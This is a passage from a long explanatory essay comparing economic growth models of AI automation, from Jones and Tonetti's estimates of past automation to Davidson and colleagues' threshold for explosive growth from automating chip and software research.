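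Davidson put a similar argument to Benjamin Jones, an economist who reviewed the 2021 report (not the Charles Jones mentioned earlier). Average world income is about $10,000 a year. If everyone lived like people who now spend $1 million a year, output would be a hundred times as large, and reaching that level would take 18 years at 30% annual growth. Jones replied that most of the world is poor because of problems such as corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and saw no explanation of how AI would solve them.

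Erdil and Besiroglu also go through the objections and judge how likely each one is to prevent explosive growth.

| Objection | When it would succeed | How likely it is to prevent explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Restrictions last for decades and cover most of the world | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or other fixed inputs run short | They take more than about a third of income | Unlikely |
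| Automation is slow | Its effects are spread over many decades | Unlikely |
| People cannot rely on AI to do what they want | About a quarter of tasks stay human and σ is about a third | Unlikely |
| Research gets harder than expected | r is lower than 0.32 and returns to other inputs diminish strongly | Very unlikely |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Errors are large and all in the same direction | Unlikely |

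On fixed inputs, they point out that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much solar energy as people use, and that built-up land covers only about 1.5 million of 100 million habitable square kilometers. Even if output could grow only in proportion to built-up land, it could rise nearly seventyfold, enough for 16 years of growth at 30%. Land and energy therefore need not run out soon, but these figures don't show how quickly anyone could build on the land or collect the energy.

 

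The objection that automation may be slow comes closer to succeeding than one would expect from the word "unlikely". If automation raised output ten-thousandfold over 80 years, growth would average only 12% a year. For growth to average 30%, the same increase would have to take 35 years or less, and Erdil and Besiroglu think the slowest plausible transition would take 30 to 40. They add that most of the growth would come near the end, because when tasks depend on each other, automating the last few removes the last bottlenecks.

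Several of the objections depend on σ, so if one succeeds, others probably will too. Overall, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

### Experiments and waiting

Benjamin Jones doubts that more thinking would speed up research by nearly as much as the ideas equation implies. Many theories fit any given set of facts, so scientists need new observations to choose between them, and those take time to collect. If testing a machine physicist's theory required a larger particle collider, the test would have to wait until someone built it. Similarly, Jones argues, self-driving cars replace the driver, but adding more of them doesn't get people to work sooner. Large gains would require much faster vehicles, which someone has to invent and test.

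In the debate with Besiroglu, Clancy gives more examples. Diseases take time to progress, social programs take time to show effects, and engineers have to build a rocket before they can see how it fails. Much of what workers know is not written down, so a machine might have to learn some jobs on site, no faster than a human apprentice. Clancy also expects licensing and other rules to slow things down.

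Besiroglu replies that a world with a thousand times as much research effort would make far better use of the waiting time. Engineers could launch tens or hundreds of different rocket designs at once, instead of launching one, studying the explosion and trying again a year later. This would be wasteful, but a much richer economy could afford it. Besiroglu also thinks researchers could design more informative experiments, and that simulations and better use of earlier results could replace some drug trials and engineering tests.

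Parallel tests help most when researchers know in advance what they want to try, and less when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Testing a drug on more patients also won't reveal its ten-year effects in one year. Clancy calls many of Besiroglu's answers speculative, and adds that several bottlenecks together could prevent explosive growth even if no single one would. Materials might hold back one industry, data another and waiting times a third. An industry with no bottleneck might advance extremely fast, but its products would become cheap and it would shrink as a share of the economy. Jones notes that this has already happened to farming. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine, yet farming has fallen from about half of US output to a couple of percent.

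Jones and Davidson both estimated the size of this effect. Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson, using a σ of two thirds, got a fourfold rise. Neither calculation seems to account for people moving to the other half of the tasks. If they all moved, each remaining task would have twice as many workers, and output would at least double even if no task could replace another. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives an eightfold rise at Davidson's σ.

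Clancy also points out that machines have been taking over research tasks for a century without speeding up growth. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, people can put about 1% more effort into the rest, but growth stays the same if every task also gets 1% harder. Besiroglu answers that past inventions each automated a small part of production and often required expensive changes elsewhere, whereas AI that can do whatever a person can could take over many tasks at once. Clancy agrees that full automation, or a much faster pace, would make a difference, but expects many small obstacles to prevent both.

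Slow experiments would hold back the research loop more than they would hold back the loop in which machines build more machines. Davidson notes that a fully automated economy would keep growing even if technology stopped improving, as in the earlier worked example, where growth reached 28% a year. Long waits for experimental results are therefore a better argument against accelerating growth than against very fast growth.

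Davidson thinks there is a less than even chance that some bottleneck would keep growth below 30% a year, though he says he spent little time on the question. His reasons include that it could be enough for a single country to remove its bottlenecks, and that some businesses already grow at 30% a year under human managers.

Jones's doubts are partly about how long such growth could last. If income per person grew 30% a year for a century, it would end up 250 billion times as high. Jones finds it more plausible that such growth would last for a limited period, perhaps a decade.

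## Tasks that stay human: Aghion, Jones and Jones, and Jones and Tonetti

Clancy and Benjamin Jones relied mostly on examples to argue that a few slow tasks could hold back a heavily automated economy. Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had already put the same idea into a growth model in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They treat AI as the latest stage of a process of automation that began with the spinning jenny and the steam engine. In their model, output requires many different tasks, each done by either people or machines, and automation shifts tasks from people to machines.

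Aghion and colleagues start from an older model by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which σ between tasks is 1. Zeira's model reduces to the standard production function, except that the capital share a depends on how many tasks machines do. Output per person grows at the growth rate of A divided by 1 − a. If technology improves by 1% a year and a rises from one third to two thirds, growth doubles from 1.5% to 3%. The model therefore predicts that automation raises both growth and the capital share, but both stayed fairly constant for most of the twentieth century, even though machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries. Aghion and colleagues resolve this conflict by setting σ below 1, which makes every task essential.

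### Spending moves to the slow tasks

Charles Jones uses an example with two tasks in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), an article in the Journal of Economic Perspectives. One task is easy to automate and the other is hard. With σ at 0.5, output is

Y = 1 / (1/E + 1/H)

where E and H are the amounts of the easy and the hard task. Suppose people can do 10 units of the hard task, while machines do more and more of the easy one. (The numbers are illustrative.)

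| Easy task | Hard task | Output | Share of spending on the easy task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.0 | 50% |
| 100 | 10 | 9.1 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9.9 | 1% |
| No limit | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A hundredfold increase in the easy task does not quite double output. Spending on the easy task also falls sharply, because its price falls faster than its quantity rises. The economist William Baumol described this pattern in 1967. Manufacturing, like farming, has shrunk as a share of the economy, while many services that improved slowly have grown. Aghion and colleagues write that growth ultimately depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Jones gives the example of the desktop computer, which is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s. Economists have not become 100 million times as productive, because they still have to decide which matrix to invert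 and which hypothesis to test.

The Baumol effect lowers the share of income that goes to machines, and each newly automated task raises it. If the two balance, an economy can automate almost everything and still grow at a steady rate. Suppose machines take over 2% of the remaining human tasks every year. The same number of people work on fewer tasks, so they get more of each done. With σ at 0.3, output per person grows in the long run by 2%/(1 − 0.3), or 2.9% a year. If people do half of all tasks today, they will do 7% in a century and 1% in two centuries, and growth will still be 2.9%. Aghion and colleagues apply the same reasoning to research and find that a few slow steps can prevent explosive growth there too.

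### Dating seventy years of automation

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use a model of this kind to measure how much of past US growth came from automation, then run it forward to see what AI might do. In their model, people and machines are perfect substitutes within a task, but the tasks are poor substitutes for each other (σ = 0.3). Both people and machines can get better at each task over time.

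A firm gives a task to machines once they become cheaper than people. The two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so the firm saves money only later, as machines keep improving and people hardly do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in private business have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. At that rate, a robot welder that initially costs as much per weld as a human welder would cost half as much as the human about 20 years later.

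To get this estimate, Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks machines did in each decade. No official statistics record that, so they used OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool. They asked it to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each sector, such as attaching tires or managing the factory. Each task had to be one that people could do in principle and that existed both in 1950 and today. The tool then estimated how much of each task machines did at various dates, and they averaged the estimates. For private business as a whole, the automation share f was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Machines therefore took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

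The other figures follow from official data on output, workers and capital:

1. With σ at 0.3, moving people onto fewer tasks should have raised the productivity of labor by 1.7%/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4% a year.
2. It actually rose by 2.3% a year, which leaves −0.1% for people getting better at their tasks and for all other improvements, such as better products.
3. Total factor productivity grew by 1.2% a year, so better machines must explain all of it. Machines received about 35% of income, which means that they must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people.

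People hardly improved partly because the official data already exclude the gains from education. Jones and Tonetti also doubt that a graduate without a computer inverts matrices much better today than in 1950. They treat 3.6 points as a minimum. They assume that firms tend to automate the tasks where labor is most expensive, partly because of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa.

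Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. In private business, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared because of the Baumol effect. Machines already did a third of tasks. Those tasks would have become very cheap, and capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing instead of rising to 42%. Machines would have improved at the same speed, but the improvements would have added little to total output.

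The loss is smaller for single industries. Stopping automation in 1987 would have removed 57% of productivity growth in motor vehicles, 50% in retail and software, and 20% in computers. These comparisons cover only 30 years, so the machines' share of income has less time to shrink. In farming, where the comparison starts in 1950, the loss is 28%.

The 87% depends heavily on the dates estimated by the AI tool, Deep Research. If machines took over tasks at half the speed it estimated, their advantage over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti report no figure for the lost growth in that case. They call the dating a "heroic measurement" and plan to repeat it many times to estimate the error. Repetition would show whether the tool gives consistent answers, but those answers could still be wrong, for example about how much of factory management machines did in 1957.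 Checking a sample of tasks against historical records would be a better test.

### What infinite productivity would add

The same model can answer a more extreme question. Suppose machines became infinitely productive at some set of tasks, and nothing else changed. If those tasks make up a share s of all costs, output would be multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of US output. Jones and Tonetti use a share of one third for all cognitive work, because labor receives about two thirds of income and they assume that half of this pays for work someone could do remotely at a computer.

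| | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (s = 2%) | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| All cognitive work (s = one third) | +19% | +50% | +238% |

At a σ of 0.5, unlimited free software would make the economy only about 2% richer. Even unlimited cognitive work would raise output by only about 19% at Jones and Tonetti's preferred σ (they print 18%, a slight rounding error). The article in the Journal of Economic Perspectives also gives 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the journal's managing editor. But in that article cognitive work makes up half of the economy, so a 19% gain implies a σ of about 0.2. At 0.3 the gain would be 35%.

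Like Benjamin Jones's and Davidson's estimates for infinitely productive AI, these figures leave out the gain from people moving to other tasks. Suppose that cognitive work, manual work and machinery each make up a third of costs, σ is 0.3, and all the office workers move to manual work and do it as well as those already there. Output in the same model would rise by 48% instead of 19%. With enough investment to double the machinery as well, it would rise by 138%. Office workers may be worse at manual work than the people already doing it, so the true gain probably lies between the figures with and without the move. It would still be a one-time gain, but much larger than the table suggests.

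The difference grows as machines do more tasks. If machines were infinitely productive at 95% of tasks, the formula would give an economy 3.6 times as large. If all the people and equipment also moved to the remaining 5%, the economy would be about 72 times as large. Jones and Tonetti's simulations let workers move, so the small numbers in the table are a poor guide to the later results.

### Two simulations

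Jones and Tonetti add research to the model for their simulations. The economy spends part of its output on finding ideas, ideas improve the machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. Ideas get harder to find at about the rate that Bloom and colleagues measured, so r is about a third. People get 0.5% better at their tasks each year, a figure that Jones and Tonetti chose by judgment.

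They run the model twice, first assuming that AI continues the historical pattern in private business, and then assuming that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Private business | Computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' advantage in yearly improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth of output per person at the start, in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
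| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Long run, if people's share of tasks shrinks toward zero | 19% a year | Infinite income before 2060 |

In the business run, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed at 2%. In the computer run, growth passes 30% a year during the 2050s. That run starts with growth at about twice the actual rate, so it is an extreme case rather than a forecast. Jones and Tonetti expect the real path to mix the two.

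Whether growth explodes depends on how strongly research feeds back into output, and the loop can be traced as in Davidson's case of machine researchers. Suppose spending on research doubles once. The stock of ideas then grows by a third of a doubling. Machines improve, take over more tasks, and raise output, and the extra output pays for more machines. In the business run, output eventually grows by 0.95 of a doubling, which pays for a further 0.95 of a doubling in research. The next round adds 0.90, and later rounds keep slowly shrinking. The rounds add up to 19 doublings, so growth settles at 19 times the rate of population growth, which the authors set at 1%. In the computer run, output grows by 2.06 doublings instead of 0.95, so each round is about twice as large as the one before, and output reaches infinity at a finite date.

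The long-run growth rate of 19% a year is very sensitive to the 0.95 figure because 0.95 is so close to 1. A figure of 0.9 would give long-run growth of 9% a year, 0.8 would give 4%, and anything above 1 would give explosive growth. This uncertainty hardly affects the forecast for 2060, because the economy in the business run takes more than a century to get close to its long-run rate.

The results have also changed between versions. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti warned that their numbers would change and put the machines' advantage at 5 points a year or more. Charles Jones's slides from a May talk include newer simulations than the March draft.

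| Version (2026) | Business run: income above trend in 2040 | Business run: income above trend in 2060 | Computer run: growth in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4% | 19% | – |
| March | 3% | 13% | 9.6% |
| May | 4% | 15% | 13.0% |

The business run has barely changed, but the faster run, which the May slides call "Moore's Law Everywhere", has sped up considerably. Bayesian Investor's July blog post, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), cites the same 13% and gives σ as 0.2. A lower σ should slow growth in this model, so Jones and Tonetti must have changed other inputs too.

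### The last few tasks

Nobody knows whether machines will eventually do everything, so Jones and Tonetti run each simulation in three ways.

If people keep 3% of tasks forever, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Machines do the other 97% almost for free, so capital's share of income falls toward zero and the rest goes to workers. By the model's equations, reducing the share of tasks people do from 19% to 3% still raises output per person about eighteenfold, even if people get no better at their tasks. Output would grow 30% a year on average if that reduction took 11 years, but in the business run it takes more than a century.

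If machines take over the last task at some finite date, the model becomes an AK model with machines that keep improving. Growth explodes and labor's share of income goes to zero. In the business run this takes about two centuries, according to *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's (2026) summary of a seminar that Jones and Tonetti gave in February.

In the remaining case, which the authors use as their baseline, people's share of tasks shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. Capital's share of income then settles at about 36%, close to its present level. Growth either levels off or explodes, depending on the feedback just described.

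These very different futures follow indistinguishable paths for about 75 years in the business run. They differ only in how good machines are at the last few tasks, which has no effect until machines reach those tasks. If machines take over 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year, the human share takes about 109 years to fall from 19% to 3%. At the 4.2% a year measured for computers, it takes 44 years. The process speeds up over time, so the paths diverge somewhat earlier than this arithmetic gives. Nobody could therefore tell from growth statistics for the next few decades whether some tasks will stay human forever.

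Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks likely to stay human for several decades are helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sports. People do some of these because machines cannot do them yet. Professional sports are more like Hanson's human-only jobs, which better machines would not take over. The distinction matters in the long run because research can make machines more capable but cannot open human-only jobs to them.

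### Machines that get cheaper but no better

In the model, a machine's productivity is the amount of a task it does per unit of capital. If a machine nurse is no better than a human nurse but next year's version costs half as much, the same investment buys twice as much nursing, so productivity doubles. Everything in the simulations could therefore hold even if machines never did better work than humans, as long as they kept getting cheaper or faster.

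They would not have to get cheaper very quickly. An advantage of 3.6 points a year compounds to a factor of 15 over 75 years. At Hanson's rate, with prices halving every two years, reaching that factor takes eight years. In Zhu's data, companies cut the price of an unchanged AI model by 10% a year, which is close to the 9.5 points of the computer run. Physical work by machines is a harder case, because motors, metal and electricity get cheaper much more slowly than computation.

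However, Jones and Tonetti took their rates of improvement from machines that had no such ceiling. Some of the past gains came from machines doing a task better than any person could. For example, no number of workers could etch a modern computer chip by hand. A ceiling might remove these gains and leave only those from lower cost.

Nobody has measured how large the first part is, but its effect could be large. If the ceiling halved the rate at which new ideas improve machines, then by Jones and Tonetti's formula the feedback figure in the business run would fall from 0.95 to 0.56, and long-run growth would fall from 19% a year to 1.3%. In the computer run, the feedback figure would fall from 2.06 to 1.11, so growth would still explode, but later. So whether human-level AI is enough for explosive growth in this model depends on how fast machines improve to begin with.

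The ceiling might also keep some tasks human, because a machine that merely matches a competent person may be unable to do what only a few exceptional people can. If such tasks are essential, the economy ends up in the case where growth fades. But machines do not need to be exceptional to take over most of today's jobs, so the ceiling would matter mainly near the end of automation.

### How easily one task replaces another

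Jones and Tonetti base their σ of 0.3 on estimates of how easily machines replace workers, which are nearly always below 1. A meta-analysis found 0.3, and two recent papers found 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. In the model, firms can respond to higher wages by automating more tasks as well as by doing less of the expensive ones, so σ between tasks must be lower than these estimates. It could therefore be 0.2 or 0.3, or even 0.5 if the higher estimates are right.

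The other evidence is the share of US business income that goes to the owners of computers. It rose from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If σ were above 1, the share should have risen as computers got cheaper. The 1990s increase is consistent with a low σ, because firms were giving computers new tasks at the time. But because the share depends on both σ and the speed of automation, it cannot determine σ by itself.

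The choice of σ matters more for the distant future than for the next few decades. Jones and Tonetti approximate the feedback figure by combining σ with the past speed of automation. In the business run, the figure is about 0.88 when σ is 0.2, which implies long-run growth of 7% a year. When σ is 0.5, the figure is 1.3, and growth explodes even though machines improve no faster than they have since 1950.

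There is some evidence against a σ as high as 0.5. At that value, stopping automation in 1950 would have removed 134% of later productivity growth, so productivity would have fallen. This is possible only if people or organizations got steadily worse at their work for 70 years. More likely, either σ is lower or Deep Research overestimated the speed of automation. At a σ of 0.1, stopping automation would have removed 57% of growth, so automation still accounts for most of it.

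Using a single σ for the whole economy is also a strong simplification, because some tasks depend on each other more than others. A car is useless without brakes, but a country with too few violin teachers can still produce cars. Some human work may therefore be inessential, as in Restrepo's model. Jones and Tonetti's model treats every task as essential and keeps the list of tasks fixed forever. It allows new ways of doing an old task, such as tilling a field with a satellite-guided tractor, but it doesn't allow people to stop needing a task altogether, which would remove a weak link without a machine having to master it.

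### Past machines as a guide to AI

The argument for using the past as a guide is that many earlier inventions also looked as if they would transform growth. Electricity, engines, computers and the internet spread through the whole economy without lifting US growth above its usual 2% or so a year. Jones suggests that growth might have slowed without them, because ideas get harder to find, and that AI may only keep growth near 2% for a few more decades. New technologies also take a long time to spread. Factories had to change their layout before they benefited from small electric motors, and self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the US military's research agency held a race for them in 2005.

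Jones does not think that this settles the matter. The same article says that growth could pass 5% a year if AI removes almost all the weak links, and calls both rapid acceleration and business as usual plausible. It adds that harm could come sooner than the benefits. Raising output requires progress on nearly all the links in a chain, while an attacker with a powerful AI has to break only one. (After finishing the article, Jones took leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic from June 30, 2026.)

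In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces most of the disagreement over growth to these bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor thinks the disagreement is mainly about the speed of automation. Earlier machines each did one thing, whereas AI systems now apply what they learn on one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the sector, so they would show little of this change. Bayesian Investor expects robots that do general labor as well as a typical person around 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. The remaining bottlenecks would then be things like energy, and σ between human and machine tasks would no longer matter.

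This is a reasonable objection to the business run, which extends a trend that began long before modern AI. Jones's own article reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete half the time has grown from about nine seconds in 2020 to 12 hours in mid-2026. The 1.7% a year doesn't reflect that progress. But the evidence is much weaker for physical work. Bayesian Investor says that robot software is nearly good enough and that ordinary engineering will solve the rest, but supports this mainly with progress on cognitive tasks and two papers on robot dexterity. A robot that can tie a shoelace in a laboratory may still be years away from rewiring an old house at a price anyone would pay.

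In the model, with σ at 0.3 and a steady capital share, output per person also grows 30% a year only if machines take over nearly a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year, more than ten times the rate since 1950. At that speed, the human share of tasks would fall from 19% to 3% in about a decade. Bayesian Investor's timeline for robots implies automation at least that fast, while the computer run starts at about 4% a year.

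## How much automation is enough: the 2026 model of Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek

The models described so far treat research as one activity with one value of r, but a doubling of research effort has improved computer chips far more than technology in general. In 2026 Tom Davidson, who wrote the 2021 report, and the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek published a model with separate sectors for chip research and AI software research. They used it to ask how much of the work in each sector machines would have to do before growth explodes.

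Their answer is 13%, if the figure is the same in every sector. In the 2021 report, machines had to earn about three quarters of the income in both research and production. The new threshold is so much lower mainly because of the high past returns to chip research. It also assumes that the remaining human tasks do not hold the economy back, an assumption that a later part of the paper drops. (Korinek has since joined the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to one of the companies trying to automate AI research, but did this work at the University of Virginia.)

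### Four sectors and one pool of machine workers

One sector makes goods and services, and the other three do research. Software research makes AI programs more efficient, chip research gets more computation out of each dollar spent on chips, and general research improves A, the technology that the rest of the economy uses. Each sector has its own automation share: f_Y for goods, f_S for software research, f_H for chip research (H for hardware) and f_A for general research.

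All four sectors draw on the same pool of machine workers, and three things determine its size:

machine workers = spending on chips × computation per dollar × software efficiency

Suppose an economy's chips can run 1 million machine workers. With twice as many chips, it can run 2 million. If the chips also become twice as good, it can run 4 million, and if new software needs half as much computation for the same work, it can run 8 million. A doubling of software in this model means twice as much human-equivalent work from the same chips, so the model does not require any of the 8 million workers to do better work than a human.

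The shared pool also lets progress in one sector speed up the others. More efficient software and better chips both add machine workers to chip research, general research and the production of goods. Davidson and colleagues call this the technological feedback loop. General research works mostly through a second, economic loop, in which higher output pays for more chips and research.

The loops differ in speed. A company can use better software in its own research almost immediately, but *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that better hardware usually has to wait years for manufacturing and construction. The explosion condition does not include these delays. It shows whether growth would eventually become explosive, but not when.

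### The condition, term by term

The condition is derived by doubling the number of machine workers once and adding up the further doublings this causes. For now, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is assumed to be 1.

1. In goods production, machines do a fraction f_Y of the tasks, so twice as many machine workers raise output by f_Y of a doubling, once the stock of ordinary equipment has grown along with output. The extra output buys that much more computing hardware.
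2. In software research, effort rises by f_S of a doubling. Each doubling of effort doubles software r_S times, so software improves by f_S·r_S doublings.
3. In chip research, the same reasoning gives f_H·r_H doublings of computation per dollar.
4. In general research, technology improves by f_A·r_A doublings. As in the earlier case of machine researchers, output then rises by f_A·r_A/(1 − a) doublings, and spending on chips rises with it.

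The size of the pool is a product of spending, chip quality and software, so the doublings add up. Growth explodes if the first doubling pays for more than one further doubling:

f_Y + f_S·r_S + f_H·r_H + f_A·r_A/(1 − a) > 1

The left-hand side is the test figure. Davidson and colleagues set r to about 1 for software, 5 for chips and 0.32 for general research. They set labor's share, 1 − a, to 0.6.

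| Sector | r | Contribution if machines did all of the sector's work | Contribution if they did 13.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | – | 1 | 0.13 |
| Software research | 1 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Chip research | 5 | 5 | 0.67 |
| General research | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Test figure | | 7.53 | 1.00 |

Some of the earlier models are special cases of this one. If machines make all the goods and do no research, the test figure is exactly 1, and output grows at a steady rate, as in an AK model. If machines do all the general research and nothing else, the figure is 0.53, as in Davidson's case of machine researchers and human workers, where the feedback loop faded out.

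A fixed input such as land changes the threshold very little. Suppose land takes 10% of income in goods production, which lowers labor's share from 0.6 to 0.5. The goods term then drops from f_Y to 0.83·f_Y, which is enough to stop an economy that automates only goods from growing forever. But the threshold for equal automation in every sector rises only from 13.3% to 13.6%, because most of the test figure comes from chip research, which uses no land in this version.

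### Three ways to reach the threshold

The 13% in the first case has to include 13% of the work of nurses, plumbers and warehouse staff, as well as of engineers and programmers. In Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' column about the paper, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, automating 8% of tasks in every sector is enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate. The effect rises faster than the share of tasks automated because each round of the loop feeds the next. At 8% the test figure is 0.6, so an initial doubling of machine workers leads to about 2.5 doublings in total before the loop fades out. At 12% the test figure is 0.9, and the total is about ten doublings.

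The second way is to automate only chip research. If machines do 20% of this research and no other work, doubling the number of machine workers raises the effort in chip research by 15%, which is a fifth of a doubling on a log scale. With r at 5, a lasting 15% rise in research doubles the computation per dollar. The same spending then runs twice as many machine workers, which puts the loop at the threshold, and automating more than 20% makes it explosive.

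According to the column, automating a task in chip research matters about ten times as much as automating one in the production of goods. Under the condition above, it matters five times as much as in goods production and roughly ten times as much as in general research. Either way, a few hundred thousand engineers in one industry would influence the result more than most of the world's workforce, which is a reason to be cautious about the value of 5.

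The third way is to automate only software research. Even full automation brings the test figure only to 1, because each doubling of machine workers doubles software just once. If the amount of hardware stays the same, software then improves at a steady pace. Adding any automation in another sector pushes the figure above 1.

Automation is likely to be uneven across sectors. Anthropic has reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If machines did exactly 26% of software research everywhere, the other sectors would each have to reach about 11% automation for growth to explode. This comparison is loose because Anthropic's figure is one company's count of completed work, while the model uses the share of tasks weighted by their cost.

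### A singularity in six years

Davidson and colleagues also simulate an economy in which machines do all software research and 5% of the tasks in the other three sectors. In this simulation, output reaches infinity within six years. The test figure is 1.33, the sum of 1 from software, 0.25 from chips, 0.05 from goods and 0.03 from general research.

The simulation shows how strong the loops can be under favorable conditions, but it is a poor forecast. Automation happens all at once, so software research passes immediately from human teams to machines. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer has enough compute to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands of people. The simulated economy therefore starts with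 an enormous jump in research effort, which a gradual transition would spread over years.

The simulation also starts from the extraordinarily high current growth rates of software and chips, and it assumes investment rates that the paper itself calls unrealistic. The world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to the column. Another six years at that pace would multiply it by about 1,250. Even if each dollar came to buy ten times as much compute, yearly spending on chips would have to rise about 125-fold. US investment in AI data centers was already 1.4% of national output in early 2026, so the same rise there would take it above the country's entire current output. An economy that was already growing explosively could afford this, but the first few years of spending would have to be financed before that growth arrived.

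The same equations can also give a much slower explosion. The column warns that it may take many decades if the feedback is only just strong enough. If machines do 14% of the work in every sector, the test figure is 1.05, and each round of the loop is only 5% larger than the one before. Every round that depends on chips also has to wait for factories. At this rate, the rounds take 13 steps to double in size, compared with fewer than three at a test figure of 1.33.

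### Outrunning the bottlenecks

When σ is 1, as in Zeira's model, machine workers keep the same share of a sector's labor costs however many there are, so f alone determines how much another doubling adds.

When σ is below 1, the machine workers' share of costs shrinks as they multiply, like spending on the easy task in Jones's example, and each doubling of their number adds less than the last. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening" and consider it important to the economics of AI. Later in the paper they allow for it and find that growth can still explode if machines take over new tasks fast enough.

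The required speed can be worked out for the simplest case, in which all tasks are equally important. M is the number of machine workers in a sector and L the number of people. The machines spread out over the automated tasks, so each of these gets M/f, and each human task gets L/(1 − f). With an elasticity of σ, the ratio of what the sector spends on machines to what it spends on people is

machine costs / human costs = (f/(1 − f))^(1/σ) × (L/M)^((1 − σ)/σ)

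More machine workers lower the ratio, and more automated tasks raise it. The two effects cancel out if

yearly growth of f/(1 − f) = (1 − σ) × yearly growth of M/L

The ratio of automated to human tasks has to grow 1 − σ times as fast as the number of machine workers per person. With σ at 0.5, that ratio has to double each time the number of machine workers per person quadruples. If automation is slower than this, the machines' share of costs, which takes the place of f in the explosion condition, falls. If the share starts well above the threshold, growth may speed up for a while before the condition fails.

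The next table gives the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines would have to take over each year once only a few are left.

| σ | Machine workers per person grow 30% a year | They double every year | They double every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 3% | 7% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 29% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 17% | 38% | 56% |

Every figure in the bottom row, which uses Jones and Tonetti's σ, is far above the 1.7% a year they measured for private business and the 4.2% for the computer industry. At a σ of 0.9, the computer industry's rate would be enough for machine workers to outgrow people by 30% a year, but not to double every year.

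Suppose that over the six years of the simulation, the number of machine workers grows only as fast as the stock of compute has recently, with no help from software. To keep the machines' share of labor costs steady, the share of tasks automated outside software research would have to rise from 5% to about 10% if σ is 0.9, and to 89% if σ is 0.3. If σ is 0.3 and automation stays at 5%, a tenfold increase in machine workers would cut their share of labor costs from 5% to about 0.02%. This would not happen in software research, because it has no human tasks left. Software might therefore keep improving very fast with little effect on the output of goods.

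Automation also has to accelerate to sustain an explosion, because the number of machine workers grows faster every year. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth eventually settles at a steady rate, however high the returns to research are.

Automation may well accelerate, as it does in Jones and Tonetti's simulation, where growth explodes with σ at 0.3. The two papers therefore disagree less about the mechanism than about the likely speed. Settling the matter would require evidence about which tasks will resist automation and how much they will hold back the rest. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose authors include Davidson and Korinek, says that nobody has such data.

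### How firm the estimates are

The value for chips is based on work by Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of chips every two years now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore doubled about four times in a little over four decades, while density doubled about 21 times, which gives an r of roughly 5. The record is long and consistent by the standards of the field, but it covers a single technology and is weak evidence of what will happen when transistors cannot shrink much further.

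Dividing one growth rate by another is also a crude way to measure the returns to research. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of ways to measure these returns, finds that this method probably overstates them substantially for computer chess, the field with the best data. A more careful estimate for chess is 0.825, somewhat below the value of about 1 that Davidson and colleagues use for software. *GATE* (2025), another model of AI automation, uses a value of about 1.25, based on the survey team's results for several kinds of software, including chess and computer vision. It allows for roughly a tenfold range of uncertainty in one of the inputs to that value.

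Estimates for AI research are higher. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill got central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three of its subfields. How much these differences matter depends on which sectors are automated.

| Values of r | Threshold if all sectors are equally automated | Automation needed elsewhere if machines do all software research |
|---|---|---|
| As in the paper | 13% | Any at all |
| Chips 2.5 instead of 5 | 20% | Any at all |
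| Chips 1 | 28% | Any at all |
| Software 0.825 | 14% | 3% |
| Software 1.25 | 13% | None |
| Software 1.9 | 12% | None |

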